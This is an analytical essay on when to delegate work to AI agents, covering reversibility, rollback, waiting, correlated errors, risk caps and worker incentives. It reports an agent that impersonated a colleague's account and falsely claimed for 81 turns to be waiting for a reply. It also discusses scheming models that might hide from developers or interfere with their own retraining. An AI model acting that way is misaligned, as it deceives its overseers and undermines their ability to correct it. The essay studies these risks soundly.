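The most direct evidence on reversibility comes from AI agents, which act through tools such as file editors, databases and email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

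The 0.8% is a share of single actions, and an agent may take many in one job. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of jobs that include one is likely to be lower. Anthropic's Claude classified the actions one at a time, without information about how they fitted together, and some may have been simulations. Nearly half came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

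Counting tools rather than calls gives a much less reassuring result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility and put 115 of them, or 21%, in the least reversible class. Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can do more, 57% were in that class.

The two results are compatible if agents spend most of their time reading files and making reversible edits. But the results also suggest that the 0.8% could rise quickly as agents take on work outside software. Waghmare and Sufi describe their labels as drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a less reversible class.

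They set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it. A company can delete a public message, but people who have read it may remember it.

Even a complete backup can become less useful over time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then made legitimate changes to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping changes. Repair therefore takes more work as later changes accumulate, so slow discovery can increase H even when the mistake never becomes irreversible.

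Agents don't reliably discover their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

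In one released run, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never restored the account's name. Rewinding the agent's memory would have removed its mistaken belief but left the account renamed.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats an agent's beliefs as always reversible, because a developer can cut the later part of its context, and changes to the outside world as only partly reversible. It proposes a reversibility ratio for each task, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task starts. The ratio is useful for deciding what to delegate, but the file experiment shows that recovery also depends on what other people do after the task.

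Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out any in which an agent recovered. Still, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between sessions, similarly reports that systems increasingly notice when something has gone wrong but much less often undo the consequences. In the formula, a high d makes little difference if the repair is nearly as bad as the permanent loss.

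### Staged release, rollback and expiry dates

People can change d and m, often more cheaply than they can improve the AI or its checker, for example by releasing AI work to a small group first. Suppose a company gives an AI-written feature to a tenth of its users for four weeks, which limits any permanent loss in that period to $100,000, and that such a loss would reveal the error. If people still find errors within a week on average, the trial reduces H from about $21,000 to $4,100.

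However, a trial with a tenth of the users may reveal errors at only a tenth of the usual rate. Finding an error during the trial then takes ten weeks on average, and H falls only to about $19,700. The trial is valuable mainly if somebody is looking for errors, because otherwise most will remain when the company releases the feature to everyone.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Keeping that option open for longer lowers m. In the example, if lock-in took three years on average instead of one, H would fall from $21,000 to about $8,400. Some actions can't be rolled back, but a later action can make up for them, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes specifying these compensating actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for any action that has none. It also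 acknowledges that rollback is where existing systems fall furthest short of its design.

Rollback can also cause new errors. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. The agent may word the repeated request differently, so software that blocks exact duplicates could let it through.

An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can do harm. A company might let an agent's access to a database lapse after 90 days unless someone renews it. If discovery and lock-in each take a year on average, and expiry ends the problem at no cost, H falls from about $501,000 to $195,000. If people renew the access without checking whether anything is wrong, H stays at about $501,000. Expiry also interrupts sound work, and someone has to spend time renewing permissions that were never a problem.

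Reversibility can also determine which actions need approval beforehand. This should save time, since people would only need to check actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested the idea on 2,158 recorded runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their system would have required 1,904 approvals, slightly more than the 1,895 required by a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

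Their system was better at catching attacks than the simpler rule. In 29 runs, an attacker's instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, and the simpler rule before 18. The other 11 were caught because the system treated web visits as possible leaks, which cannot be undone, once an agent had read private data. The hoped-for reduction in approval requests did not appear.

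Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are already moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Replacing approval with monitoring is sensible for code that nobody has released yet, because d is high and m is low. It would be a poor choice for an agent that sends payments, since an interruption a minute later may be too late.

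### The value of waiting

Some actions cannot be done in stages, so the only way to keep the choice open is to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, worked out when waiting is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards.

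The same reasoning applies to a company that must destroy its old records system to use a new one designed by an AI. The new system has a 90% chance of being sound, which would be worth $200,000, and a 10% chance of having a fault that would cost $1 million. Switching today is worth $80,000 on average, so the company should switch if it has to decide now.

Suppose the company can instead wait a month, by which time tests will show whether the system is sound. If it is, the delay will have cost $30,000, leaving a gain of $170,000. The company would switch only to a sound system, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $170,000 = $153,000, or $73,000 more than switching today. Waiting is better even if the company has no dislike of risk. Switching today gives up the chance to use the test results, and an ordinary calculation of average costs and benefits leaves that out. Henry showed that planners who replace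 uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

Waiting is better only if the switch is irreversible and the month brings new information. If the company could return to the old system for $5,000, switching today would be worth $179,500 and waiting would be a mistake. If the month brought no information, the company would face the same gamble a month later, when it would be worth only $53,000. But the information can be partial. If the tests raise no false alarms, waiting is better even if they reveal only 27% of faults.

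Waiting also costs money, and in this example it stops being worthwhile once a month's delay costs more than about $111,000. Delay can have irreversible effects, which can make it the riskier choice. Suppose an AI writes a patch for a security hole. Attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting the hole each week, and an attack would cost $1 million. Each further week of review then adds about $20,000 in expected losses. If the patch has a 10% chance of being faulty and a faulty patch costs $50,000 to reverse, installing it today has an expected cost of only $5,000.

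Larry Epstein added a qualification in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). When people choose how much to commit, rather than whether to commit at all, the prospect of better information can lead them to commit either more or less. The direction depends on how the value of committing slightly more varies with what they will believe later. If that relationship is concave (curves downwards), better information favours committing less. If it is convex, better information favours committing more, and if it is neither, it can favour either.

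Expecting to learn more later can justify an irreversible expense now. For example, a company already runs an AI-written payroll system that has a 10% chance of a fault costing $1 million. It can pay a non-refundable $30,000 to keep the old system on standby, and switching back would cost another $150,000. If no warning will come, the standby system is useless, because switching back would cost $150,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. If a reliable warning will come, the company switches only when there is a fault. That saves $850,000 a tenth of the time, or $85,000 on average, which is more than the $30,000 for standby. In this case, monitoring and rollback are worth much more together than either is alone.

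### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes a setting where people can correct an AI's errors as they go. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI.

In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining can take a given decision into account. Their product, ρk, is an upper limit on the damage the AI can do before its developers correct it. If an AI sorts 1,000 customer emails a day, can lose at most $5 on each, and learns from its mistakes after a week, it could do up to $35,000 of damage in that time. With the same delay, an AI that makes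 one million-dollar decision a day could do up to $7 million of damage.

The aim is to limit how far an AI falls short of one that wants what its users want. Over T decisions, the total shortfall should grow no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total grows tenfold, so the limit on the average per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

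Quick retraining works only if its objective distinguishes good decisions from bad ones, and Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding such an objective. Without such an objective, a company could retrain its email sorter every night and never correct a mistake that nobody recognised. Christiano therefore thinks low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous in total, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

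The low-stakes setting also rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Whether a real system is low-stakes therefore depends partly on what it could do if it went wrong, which can't be determined by adding up the harm from its usual mistakes.

### Mathematics papers and safety assessments

A recent episode in mathematics came close to this ideal. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, for instance to repair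 proofs and clarify assumptions.

Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the manuscripts whose serious errors were found within a day, so it is weak evidence of how many errors remain. The episode is better evidence about H. OpenAI could repair the damage by removing three files and explaining why. This would have been harder after a year, because one error had already spread to two other papers in the same release, and outside mathematicians might by then have built on all three.

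Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks this kind of correction. In the plan they examine, AI agents and human researchers assess whether the next, more capable model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the assessment is favourable, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an overoptimistic assessment would lead the developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake. That model would then help with the research that should reveal the mistake.

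They contrast this with physics. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Physicists were wrong for decades, but the error did little lasting damage, and they could test the idea without endangering anyone.

Charlie Griffin, also at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the difference as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving patients a new drug tests it directly, but they may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in people. Griffin thinks research on making AI more capable has good options between these extremes (*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, 2026). A developer that wants a profitable AI can train it with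 a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company, and learn something at each stage. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the result.

Deploying a model doesn't necessarily lock it in, because developers can release it to a few users, watch it and withdraw it. This works well for many faults. It works less well for a scheming model, which, unlike a sign error, might try to avoid discovery and so lower d. If the model could also interfere with its own retraining or acquire resources, it would raise m as well. Discovery rates from ordinary software faults would then be far too optimistic.

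How much this matters depends on how capable the model is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Developers can therefore still learn from many of their mistakes. Griffin thinks much depends on whether lessons from these models will apply to superhuman ones, and on whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. Smooth growth would make each model a fairly safe test of methods for the next, whereas after a jump, the first serious test of a method could be on a model that its developers can no longer correct.

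The same questions determine how much a developer would gain by delaying deployment. A delay has option value only if it brings information, so the developer would have to use it to run tests that are safe and informative about the new model.

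## Rare large harms and errors across many tasks

The delegation rule evaluates each task separately, multiplying the chance of an error by its average harm. An insurer can price policies that way because it has thousands of them and can pay any single claim. A company that delegates work to an AI may have fewer tasks to spread losses across, or may be unable to absorb one large loss.

### Small error rates add up

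If a share q of finished outputs contain a missed error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a residual error rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one error is 2% for ten tasks, 18% for a hundred and 86% for a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation with a separate probability for each query. It points out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore be almost certain to appear in use, even if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

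The rule fails when a single error could end the company, but it still works when smaller errors accumulate across many tasks. If each error costs $10,000 and a thousand tasks produce two errors on average, the expected loss is $20,000, which the company can compare with its savings.

Suppose delegating saves $675 per task, as in the worked example, but a missed error would wipe out a company worth $300,000, and people doing the work by hand would never make such an error. The expected harm is $600 per task, so the rule favours delegating. After 1,000 tasks, the company has a 13.5% chance of being worth $975,000 and an 86.5% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is about $132,000, less than half of what it started with. The calculation wrongly treats H as fixed. Every successful task adds to what the company could lose, so after about 55 tasks the expected harm of the next one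 is greater than the saving.

### When errors come together

Errors are rarely independent when one model does all the tasks. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has misunderstood a tax rule, in which case it gets a tenth of the tasks wrong, and otherwise it makes no errors. The average error rate is still 0.2%.

| 1,000 tasks | Independent errors | One shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
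| Expected number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 14 |
| Chance of at least one error | 86% | 2% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | 1 in 22,000 | 2% |

In general, if any two tasks' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

nq(1 − q)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is only about 0.1, but it is multiplied by n − 1, which is 999. Correlation would help a company that a single error would ruin, because it lowers the chance of ruin from 86% to 2%. A company that can survive nine errors but not ten would be much worse off if errors were correlated.

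A single model's errors cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. A company whose tasks shared such a feature would have a far higher error rate than the model's average.

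Different models often make the same mistakes, so spreading the work over several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more alike.

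These studies compared models on the same questions, so they are only indirect evidence about errors on different tasks. But they suggest that if one model misunderstands a tax rule, another company's model could easily misunderstand it too.

Using several models can also increase the expected number of errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds an advantage in using several algorithms when the single alternative performs only as well as they do. If the best model's error rate is 0.2% and the second's is 1%, splitting the work evenly triples the expected number of errors from two to six per thousand. Accepting those extra errors to avoid a hundred errors at once is reasonable only if the second model would not have made the same hundred.

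### When a few losses dominate the average

Suppose 999 in 1,000 missed errors cost $1,000 each and the other costs $100 million. The average harm per missed error, H, is then about $101,000. A company that has recorded 100 missed errors has a 90% chance of never having seen the large loss, in which case it would estimate H at $1,000 and wrongly delegate in the worked example, where break-even harm was $60,000. If one of those 100 errors had caused the large loss, the company would estimate H at about $1 million, ten times too high.

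Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A common model, the Pareto distribution, gives the chance that a loss exceeds x as (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower value of a means a heavier tail. If m is $1,000 and a is 1.1, half of all losses are below about $1,900, but the mean is $11,000 and the worst 1% of losses make up about two-thirds of the total. If a is 1.5, the mean is $3,000, but a company with 20 recorded losses could easily mistake one case for the other. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses never settles, however many losses the company records.

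Reactor safety has the same difficulty because severe accidents are rare. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that some uncertainty in its risk estimates came from a lack of experience with such accidents, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Engineers therefore estimate the risk by working through how an accident could unfold and how likely each step is. This approach suits AI work better than averaging past losses, although people can miss steps they haven't thought of.

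### Capping the probability of catastrophe

One alternative to minimising expected cost is to set a limit, K, on the chance of any catastrophe across all n tasks. Let e now count only catastrophic errors, and suppose for the moment that rework is flawless. The expected number of missed catastrophes is then ne(1 − r). The chance of at least one can't be higher than that, even if the errors are correlated, so the company meets the cap if

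r ≥ 1 − K/(ne)

Suppose K is 1%, n is 100 and e is 5%. Without a check, the company would expect five catastrophic errors. It can allow only 0.01 expected errors, so the checker may miss at most one error in 500, which means a recall of at least 99.8%.

The table gives the recall needed to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%.

| Catastrophic error rate (e) | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
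|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | No check needed | 90% | 99% |

The best AI reviewer of research papers caught 81% of planted errors. With that recall and an e of 5%, the cap allows only one task. Reducing e is often more realistic than raising recall enough to allow many more. If the company kept the most dangerous tasks for people and e fell to 0.1% for the rest, 90% recall would be enough to delegate a hundred of them.

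Errors in rework count towards the cap too. If the checker rejects 5% of outputs and the person redoing them makes a catastrophic error 0.2% of the time, rework alone uses up the whole 1% cap over a hundred tasks.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A cap treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion alike. Finance has the same problem with value at risk, the loss that outcomes exceed only with some chosen small probability. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) objects that this measure leaves out how bad those outcomes are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes it by averaging the loss over the worst share α of outcomes. For a loss L, it equals the smallest value, over all choices of t, of

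t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) credits this form to Rockafellar and Uryasev. The best t is the point where the worst outcomes begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed t.

For the 1,000 tasks in the earlier table, with a loss of $10,000 per error, the expected loss is $20,000 whether errors are independent or come from one shared misunderstanding. With α set at 5%, independent errors give a CVaR of about $54,000, because the worst 5% of outcomes have about 5.4 errors on average. A shared misunderstanding gives a CVaR of $400,000, because the worst 5% includes the whole 2% chance of about 100 errors.

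A company can add CVaR to the delegation rule as a penalty, by choosing the option with the lowest value of

cost of the work + (1 − λ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR

where λ runs from 0, the ordinary rule, to 1, which considers only the worst outcomes. Suppose delegating all 1,000 tasks saves $100,000 of work and people would make no errors. With λ at 0.25, the company should delegate if the errors are independent, because the penalised loss is about $29,000. It should keep the work if they share a cause, because the figure is then $115,000.

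No formula determines α or λ, and CVaR is hard to estimate when α is close to zero, a problem that *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) addresses. When losses have heavy tails, CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, depends on the same unseen losses as H. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) notes that the best plan by CVaR at the start may no longer be the best one later. A company that sets its delegation policy in January might therefore want to abandon it in June, even if it has not discovered a mistake in the policy.

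### Severity classes in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have capped the probability of failures for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum average probability for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
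| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from dividing a cap on total risk among possible failures. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed aircraft systems for a tenth of them, so they wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the cap, one per billion hours. This is K/n, the same division as in the formula for recall. If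 a company skips this step and lets each of 100 independent projects run a 1% risk of catastrophe, it has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The FAA does not rely on probability estimates alone. With rare exceptions, it also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The equivalent for AI work would be to ensure that one missed error can't do catastrophic harm without a second, unrelated failure. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to put numbers on flight-crew errors, which suggests that it may also be hard to show that a human reviewer catches 99.8% of errors.

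Nuclear regulators use a similar scale. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets an upper and a lower accident frequency for each range of radiation dose. For a single facility, the upper frequency is once in 100 years for accidents that give someone off the site a dose of 10 to 100 millisieverts, once in 10,000 years for a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, and once in 100,000 years for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The risk is unacceptable above the upper frequency. Inspectors stop asking for improvements at the lower frequency, which is a hundredth of the upper one. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

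These figures are somewhat flexible. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) explains that the existing targets, which use the same frequencies, are not legal limits. The NRC told its staff to describe its safety goals as goals rather than limits. In 1980, an NRC advisory committee also proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 250 accidents that kill one person each.

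### Showing that an error rate is small

A cap is useful only if someone can show that the work meets it. Under the same rule of thumb that a company can use to decide when to stop checking, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n, because if the rate were 3/n, the chance of n successes in a row would be about 5%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

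Capping the chance of a missed catastrophe at 1% over 100 tasks allows one miss per 10,000 tasks. Confirming that rate directly would take 30,000 tasks without a missed catastrophe, or 300 times as much work as the job itself. Testing the checker separately takes less effort. The checker would have to catch every one of 1,500 planted errors to show that its recall is at least 99.8%.

Testing directly for a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers instead multiply the probabilities of separate failures. Two safeguards that each fail once in 30,000 uses will fail together about once in 900 million, but only if their failures are independent. This calculation is unreliable for AI systems that share misconceptions, because their failures are not independent.

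Kim and colleagues use the clustering of errors to reduce the number of trials needed. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million ordinary trials. Their method starts by sampling a problem's names and numbers evenly. It records which values appear in the failures, samples those values more often, and repeats this for ten rounds. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each failure to correct for the change in sampling, so a failure on an input picked 100 times as often as under even sampling counts as a hundredth of a failure.

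For most combinations of model and problem, the method needed less than half as many trials as uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer. It also distinguished between models with similar ordinary scores. On one problem, where every model was more than 99.9% accurate, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

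The method saved almost nothing when failures were common and widely spread, and some combinations failed so rarely that it had no failures to learn from. For those combinations, a million trials without a failure gave an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 per million at 99% confidence. The tests also used maths problems with known answers and took a majority vote over several attempts. A company can't generate 100,000 versions of a legal brief and mark them automatically, but it can record which features its AI's errors have in common and reserve tasks with those features for people.

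Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, which they can measure even if the query hasn't yet produced one. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to identify a deployment that is a thousand times too risky, but not to confirm that one just meets a risk limit. The forecasts also assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test.

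### The harm of not acting

A strict cap on the chance of a catastrophic error can forbid useful work, and refusing to act can also do harm. If people make catastrophic errors in 0.2% of tasks, they have an 18% chance of making at least one in 100 tasks, so a 1% cap would forbid doing those tasks by hand too. A company that applies the cap only to AI would keep the more dangerous option whenever checked AI work has a lower error rate than manual work.

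Nuclear regulation has faced this problem. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years. Its staff spent years trying to define "large release". According to the NRC's history, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support, and the NRC abandoned the attempt.

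The NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant, the alternative to a nuclear one, kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. The committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, with a goal of fewer than two. A much stricter limit might have saved a few people from radiation while leaving many more to die from coal pollution.

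Defenders of caps can answer much of this objection by applying the cap to every option, including doing nothing. Suppose delegating a security review has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and leaving the system unreviewed has a 5% chance. Neither option meets a 1% cap, so the company should delegate the review and keep looking for a better option. The objection is strongest against caps that cover only the harm people cause by acting.

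A second reply is to set two levels, as ONR does, and weigh costs against benefits for cases that fall between them. The NRC tried a version of this in 1983, valuing each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) avoided at $1,000, mainly for plants that missed a safety goal. Its advisory committee worried that such calculations would become the main factor in safety decisions when they should be only one of several. That worry is stronger for AI work, because the error rates used in the calculation are much less certain.

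Regulators can also allow exceptions. In its draft, ONR accepts periods of heightened risk, for instance when repairing a fault requires a dangerous operation, if the operator justifies them and considers how to reverse the operation if it goes wrong. Neither a short duration nor averaging the risk over a longer period is enough justification on its own. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of operators who repeatedly extend the period because they have not finished the work.

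## When the person deciding does not bear the harm

The delegation rule includes all the harm from a missed error, whoever suffers it, but people who make decisions at work mostly count their own losses. In the $1,000 task with the $200 check, suppose an error costs $200,000 but the company expects to pay only a fifth of that, because customers bear the rest. Counting only the company's losses, delegating costs $1,175 per task and working by hand costs $1,400, so the company delegates. Counting everyone's losses, delegating costs $4,575 and working by hand costs $3,000. Delegating therefore saves the company $225 per task but raises the total cost by $1,575.

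Someone who bears only part of the harm from an error may also have a reason not to check for it. Suppose a missed error would cost an employee $600 of her bonus, while correcting it would take unpaid evenings that she values at $1,000. She is better off not finding the error, even if checking takes no time.

### How a sensible worker can cost the employer money

Huang and colleagues model this situation with a worker and an employer. The worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the results. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. When the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The employer cannot directly control either choice.

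In the main example, the AI gets 35% of tasks wrong and the worker gets 25% wrong. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. The employer also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a downside.

Suppose a worker needs 2.5 points of effort to do a task by hand. Delegating it unchecked saves all of that effort but raises the chance of failure by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 points to the worker. The worker therefore gains 1.1 points overall. The employer gains 0.75 points from the saved effort but loses 2.6 from the higher chance of failure, for a net loss of 1.85. The two calculations use the same error rates and differ only in how the worker and the employer value effort and failure.

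Checking with full effort reduces the worker's payoff by one point. At that effort, a weak checker might catch 17% of the AI's errors and a skilled one 50%. The table shows the resulting average payoffs.

| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, weak checker at full effort | 2.57 | 5.69 |
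| Delegates, skilled checker at the effort the worker prefers | 3.55 | 7.34 |

The weak checker does best by delegating without checking, which gives the employer less than work by hand would. Huang and colleagues set a minimum payoff of 6.4 for a worker to count as qualified, and this worker met it before the AI arrived but no longer does. The skilled checker does best by delegating and checking, and the employer gains too. For tasks that take 2.5 points of effort, the employer gains from the AI only if the worker's full-effort check would catch at least 43% of errors.

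The worker's choice can change abruptly because the payoff from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is slightly better for the worker than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still. When the effort a task takes rises past 1.4 points, a weak checker therefore switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, and the employer's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother in this example, since a worker can start with a little checking. But a worker who switches from manual work to checked delegation has to start with a substantial check, because delegating would not be worthwhile without one.

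A better AI can make the employer worse off. Suppose a weak checker needs only one point of effort per task. When the AI's error rate is 35%, this worker does the tasks by hand and the employer gets 7.2 points. If the error rate falls to 30%, the worker's best choice is to delegate without checking, and the employer gets 6.2.

None of these workers is lazy, biased or wrong about the AI. Huang and colleagues show that harmful delegation becomes more common if the worker overestimates the AI's reliability.

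The paper proves that workers divide into those who work by hand, those who delegate without checking, and those who delegate and check, and that AI can raise or lower a worker's value to the employer, depending on how well the worker checks. The second result assumes that the employer cares more about success, relative to effort, than the worker does, and that more skilled checkers end up catching more errors. If the employer and worker had identical payoffs, AI could never lower the worker's value, because it only gives the worker more options. Allowing partial delegation makes the switches between these ways of working less abrupt but leaves the main pattern intact.

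There is much less evidence from real work. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases, and counted a reading as correct only if it matched experts on all 14 conditions. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time but read 15 cases correctly (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) alone. The AI alone read 14 correctly (36.8%), so the estimate of how many AI errors the clinician catches depends on a single case. Huang and colleagues also chose the hospital's losses themselves, and they present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of it.

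### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer who can observe checking can pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 points per unit of checking effort. In the example, this makes the skilled checker more thorough and raises the employer's payoff from 7.34 to 7.52, after paying the reward. The weak checker still doesn't check. A larger reward would get this worker to check, but even a full-effort check would give the employer less than work by hand, so the employer would do better to forbid the delegation.

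An employer can often observe only results. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (Bastani and Cachon, 2025) showed that paying for results becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives this as a special case of a more general theorem. In its model, a worker can submit the AI's output unchanged or make an effort to find and correct errors. The employer can't observe the effort, and pay can't fall below zero.

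Suppose the employer pays a bonus B for each correct output. A check that costs the worker V raises the chance of earning the bonus by er, the chance that the AI makes an error and the worker catches it. The worker therefore checks only if

erB ≥ V

The next table assumes a check that costs the worker $200 and catches 80% of errors. The last column gives the smallest H − P (how much more a missed error costs than a caught one) at which the employer gains by paying the bonus.

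| AI error rate | Bonus per correct output | Smallest H − P |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,500 | $31,000 |
| 1% | $25,000 | $3.1 million |
| 0.1% | $250,000 | $310 million |

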